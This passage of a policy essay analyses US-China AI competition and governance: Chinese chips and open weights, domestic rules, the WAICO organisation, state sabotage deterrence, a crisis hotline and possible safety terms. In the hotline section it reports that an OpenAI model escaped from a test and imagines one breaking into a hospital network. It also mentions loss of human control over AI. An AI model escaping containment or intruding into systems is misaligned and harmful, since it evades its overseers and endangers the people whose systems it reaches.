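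The Chinese government might itself stop its companies from releasing model weights. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be allowed to download their weights. Such a limit would keep a dangerous Chinese model off the internet before anyone could copy it, which no American sanction can do. It would also take away much of what makes Chinese AI attractive abroad. If any restriction was in place by November, it did not stop Moonshot from releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro that month.

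### How far Chinese chips have come

Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, up from almost nothing a few years earlier, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Inversion*. Nvidia's share fell from about 95% at its peak to 55%. InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that by the end of its 2026 financial year, in January, Nvidia said it was effectively shut out of China's data-centre computing market. At the Shanghai conference, Huawei showed its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links many chips into one system for training large models. Using more chips can partly make up for weaker ones, but it takes more electricity.

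Beijing has promoted this change. In November 2025 it told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and in December it required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times. Reports conflict on whether it has allowed imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Trivium China wrote in January that Beijing appeared to have approved them, while China AI Dispatch says that it continued to block them.

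A 41% share overstates China's independence, because American controls had removed the strongest competitors from the market. Chinese companies still rented about a quarter of their computing power from abroad in October 2026, probably because Huawei could not supply everything they needed. But Beijing is preparing for a cut-off, and each year of preparation weakens the American threat.

### China's rules at home

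China regulates its AI developers more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules on training data and content, and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. China's central government also does more than the U.S. government to coordinate companies, according to Hugging Face's *China's AI Policies* (2026).

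Much of China's AI regulation protects the Communist Party. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), Wong and Fedasiuk argue that Chinese officials have so far treated model safety mainly as a matter of regime security. They cite a government think tank's safety benchmark that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and major national policies. That part of the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would help someone write a computer virus.

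The two countries' concerns overlap, though. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a set of guidelines from September 2025, also covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the loss of human control. Chinese regulators could add a hacking test to their existing reviews without creating a new agency. But those reviews would need to cover more models, because the 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public. A laboratory could largely avoid the rules by training a dangerous model for internal use or releasing it only to foreigners.

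This makes the second option, copying the rules without accepting inspection, fairly easy for Beijing. It would give Americans some protection but no proof that Chinese developers were following the rules. If a Chinese institute certified a model as safe, US officials would have to trust the institute or test the model themselves after its release.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China also wants a forum where it can help write international AI rules. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Its official aim is to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to guide AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

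360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* lists all the founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, including Russia, Pakistan, Kenya, South Africa, Serbia and Kazakhstan. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia are also founders, and Washington imposed new chip licensing requirements on all three in November. Eight more countries signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* counts 38 signatories by November and says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, though that may be only the date of Russia's acceptance.

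WAICO deals only with civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the agreement article by article. It is meant to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, help them build their skills, encourage open-source development and align national strategies, rules and technical standards. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force.

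A Council of all members makes decisions by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Two-thirds of the membership must attend, which is 20 of the 29 members. If only 20 attended and all voted, 14 votes would carry a decision. China has no veto, but it hosts the organisation and can offer members AI models and training. At the launch, Xi announced 5,000 training places for developing countries.

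None of the functions Magliveras describes for WAICO involves inspecting laboratories or punishing breaches, so it rivals American leadership much more than American policing. Magliveras thinks it could still produce binding rules, which might shape discussions at the UN. Blablová is more sceptical, and sees it so far mostly as a way of grouping projects that China was already running with individual countries.

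Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the Norwegian-Finnish call for mandatory tests, so a country can join China's organisation and still support safety rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

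### Exclusive circles and influence

IAPP's *A view from DC* interprets WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised such groups at the Security Council in September. According to The Irish Times, he said that "cobbling together exclusive small circles" and forcing countries to pick sides served a few powers that wanted to monopolise technology and pursue "digital hegemony". He argued that every country should be free to choose AI products according to its own needs and market forces, and called for a global framework based on consensus.

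His complaint will appeal to countries such as Brazil that want to keep both suppliers, but it is less convincing because China uses its own supplies in the same way. Under the October notice, a Japanese magnet maker would have needed Beijing's permission to choose its customers, and China later cut off 20 Japanese organisations during a dispute with Tokyo.

Many American analysts think China's diplomacy is mainly a bid for influence. Wong and Fedasiuk say that Chinese standards could help Chinese companies sell abroad while raising costs for American ones, and that Beijing gains prestige from governance talks even if its contribution is mostly symbolic. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) likewise describes a shift from exporting infrastructure towards reshaping international norms and institutions.

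They may be right about the motive, but a government can seek influence and fear accidents at the same time. The companies that asked in the summer for American standards also stood to gain from them. Wong and Fedasiuk conclude that Washington should join international talks and shape the rules, advice the Trump administration has rejected. By staying away, the United States leaves China as the only leading AI power offering to write rules with everyone else.

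### Racing and sabotage

A country that expects to be locked out of American chips permanently has a reason to race, and possibly to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, argues that any great power would act to stop a rival from building AI that could dominate it. It could first spy on the project, then secretly sabotage it, then openly attack its data centres with cyberweapons, and finally bomb them. Each country knows that the others can do this, so none should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build large data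 centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

Critics doubt that the standoff would be stable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but here a government would have to guess which training run would give a rival a decisive advantage, and strike first. Developers can also spread their work across many sites and keep copies of their weights, so sabotage might delay them by only a few months. And a strike on a data centre could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent.

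An American enforcer would make the problem worse. If it held back Chinese laboratories while American ones advanced quickly, Beijing could easily see enforcement as a bid for dominance, and it might be right. Suppose China expects to lose L from a permanent lock-out, sabotage has a probability s of preventing it, and the American response would inflict a loss of R on China. Sabotage is worthwhile for China if s × L > R. If s is 0.5 and R is 10, China would attack if it expected to lose more than 20 from the lock-out.

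Washington could lower s by protecting its data centres better, raise R by threatening a harsher response, or offer China a way back to American supplies. If that offer cut the expected loss from 30 to 15, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile. Only the offer also gives Chinese developers a reason to follow a safety rule.

### The hotline

At the Washington summit in September, the United States and China took a first step towards managing these dangers together. Announcements from both governments, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), say they agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

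The White House text calls the technology "super intelligence" and says that both leaders agreed to use the term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. More importantly, the White House text does not say who would run the channel, how it would work or which incidents would count, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026) notes. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. He wanted the two countries to move from opacity to more transparency, according to Ion (2026), in *Nou acord între SUA și China pentru inteligența artificială*.

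A hotline could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an American model escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese hospital's network instead of an American company's. Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the US government. A call within hours, with technical details they could check, would give them a reason not to retaliate.

It would not reveal a secret training run or a skipped test, because each side reports only what it chooses to. In the earlier repeated game, cooperation held if d, the value of each round relative to the one before, was greater than one third. That assumed each state discovered cheating after one round. If cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the condition becomes dᵏ > 1/3, so d must exceed 0.58 when k = 2 and 0.76 when k = 4. Both states must therefore place more value on future rounds the longer a breach can stay hidden, but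 they place less value on them in a race that either side thinks it could win soon.

### Enforcement or agreement

One advantage of American enforcement is that Washington can start without China's consent. An agreement with China could give Washington information from Chinese companies and regulators that sanctions cannot obtain, but each side would have to rely on the other wanting to keep the deal. Singer (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the two countries cannot make AI safe on their own but must lay the foundation for everyone else.

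China has accepted a limited rule before. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule applied equally to both countries, fitted what each already wanted and required no inspections. Xi has repeatedly called for human control over AI, which suggests that a few more rules could apply equally to both countries and fit what each already wants. But Chatham House points out that human control in China in effect means control by Communist Party bodies.

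China has published no list of terms, so the table is an estimate based on its interests.

| Possible rule | China's own reason to accept | What it would probably want |
|---|---|---|
| Report dangerous AI incidents to each other | Fewer surprises, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | The same duty for the United States, and no sanctions over honest reports |
| Test models for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Criminals and terrorists could use such models in China too | Tests by Chinese institutes, with American acceptance of the results |
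| Keep the most dangerous weights unpublished | Protection from misuse, and control over valuable technology | Compensation for lost influence abroad, such as more chips |
| Let foreigners inspect laboratories | Very little, unless it could inspect American ones | Equal access in the United States, and a lasting change in chip controls |
| Slow the development of frontier AI | Fear that the United States will win the race or lose control of its models | A verified American slowdown, and assurance against a permanent lock-out |

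The first two rules look achievable without a sweeping deal. Beijing would accept testing more readily if both governments agreed on the methods and each ran its own tests. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than comparable Western ones, so better testing within China would help even if no American saw the results. The 2022 deal on audit inspections, in which Chinese officials handed over the documents, is a possible model for going a little further.

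A rule on open weights would be harder to agree on, because open models are the best thing China offers the rest of the world. A complete ban would probably fail. A narrower rule might require developers to withhold weights only for models above an agreed level of hacking or biological skill, and both countries would have to apply it to their own companies. If Beijing is already considering limits on foreign downloads, Washington could ask it to include a safety test in the criteria for those limits and offer a fixed supply of chips in return.

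That offer would be unpopular in Washington, where opponents would say it rewarded China for something China might have done anyway. They could be right, and the chips would also strengthen Chinese developers. An agreement could limit the risk by releasing the chips in stages and stopping deliveries if a company published a model it should have withheld. Beijing would want similar protection and could, for instance, issue its rare-earth licences in stages too.
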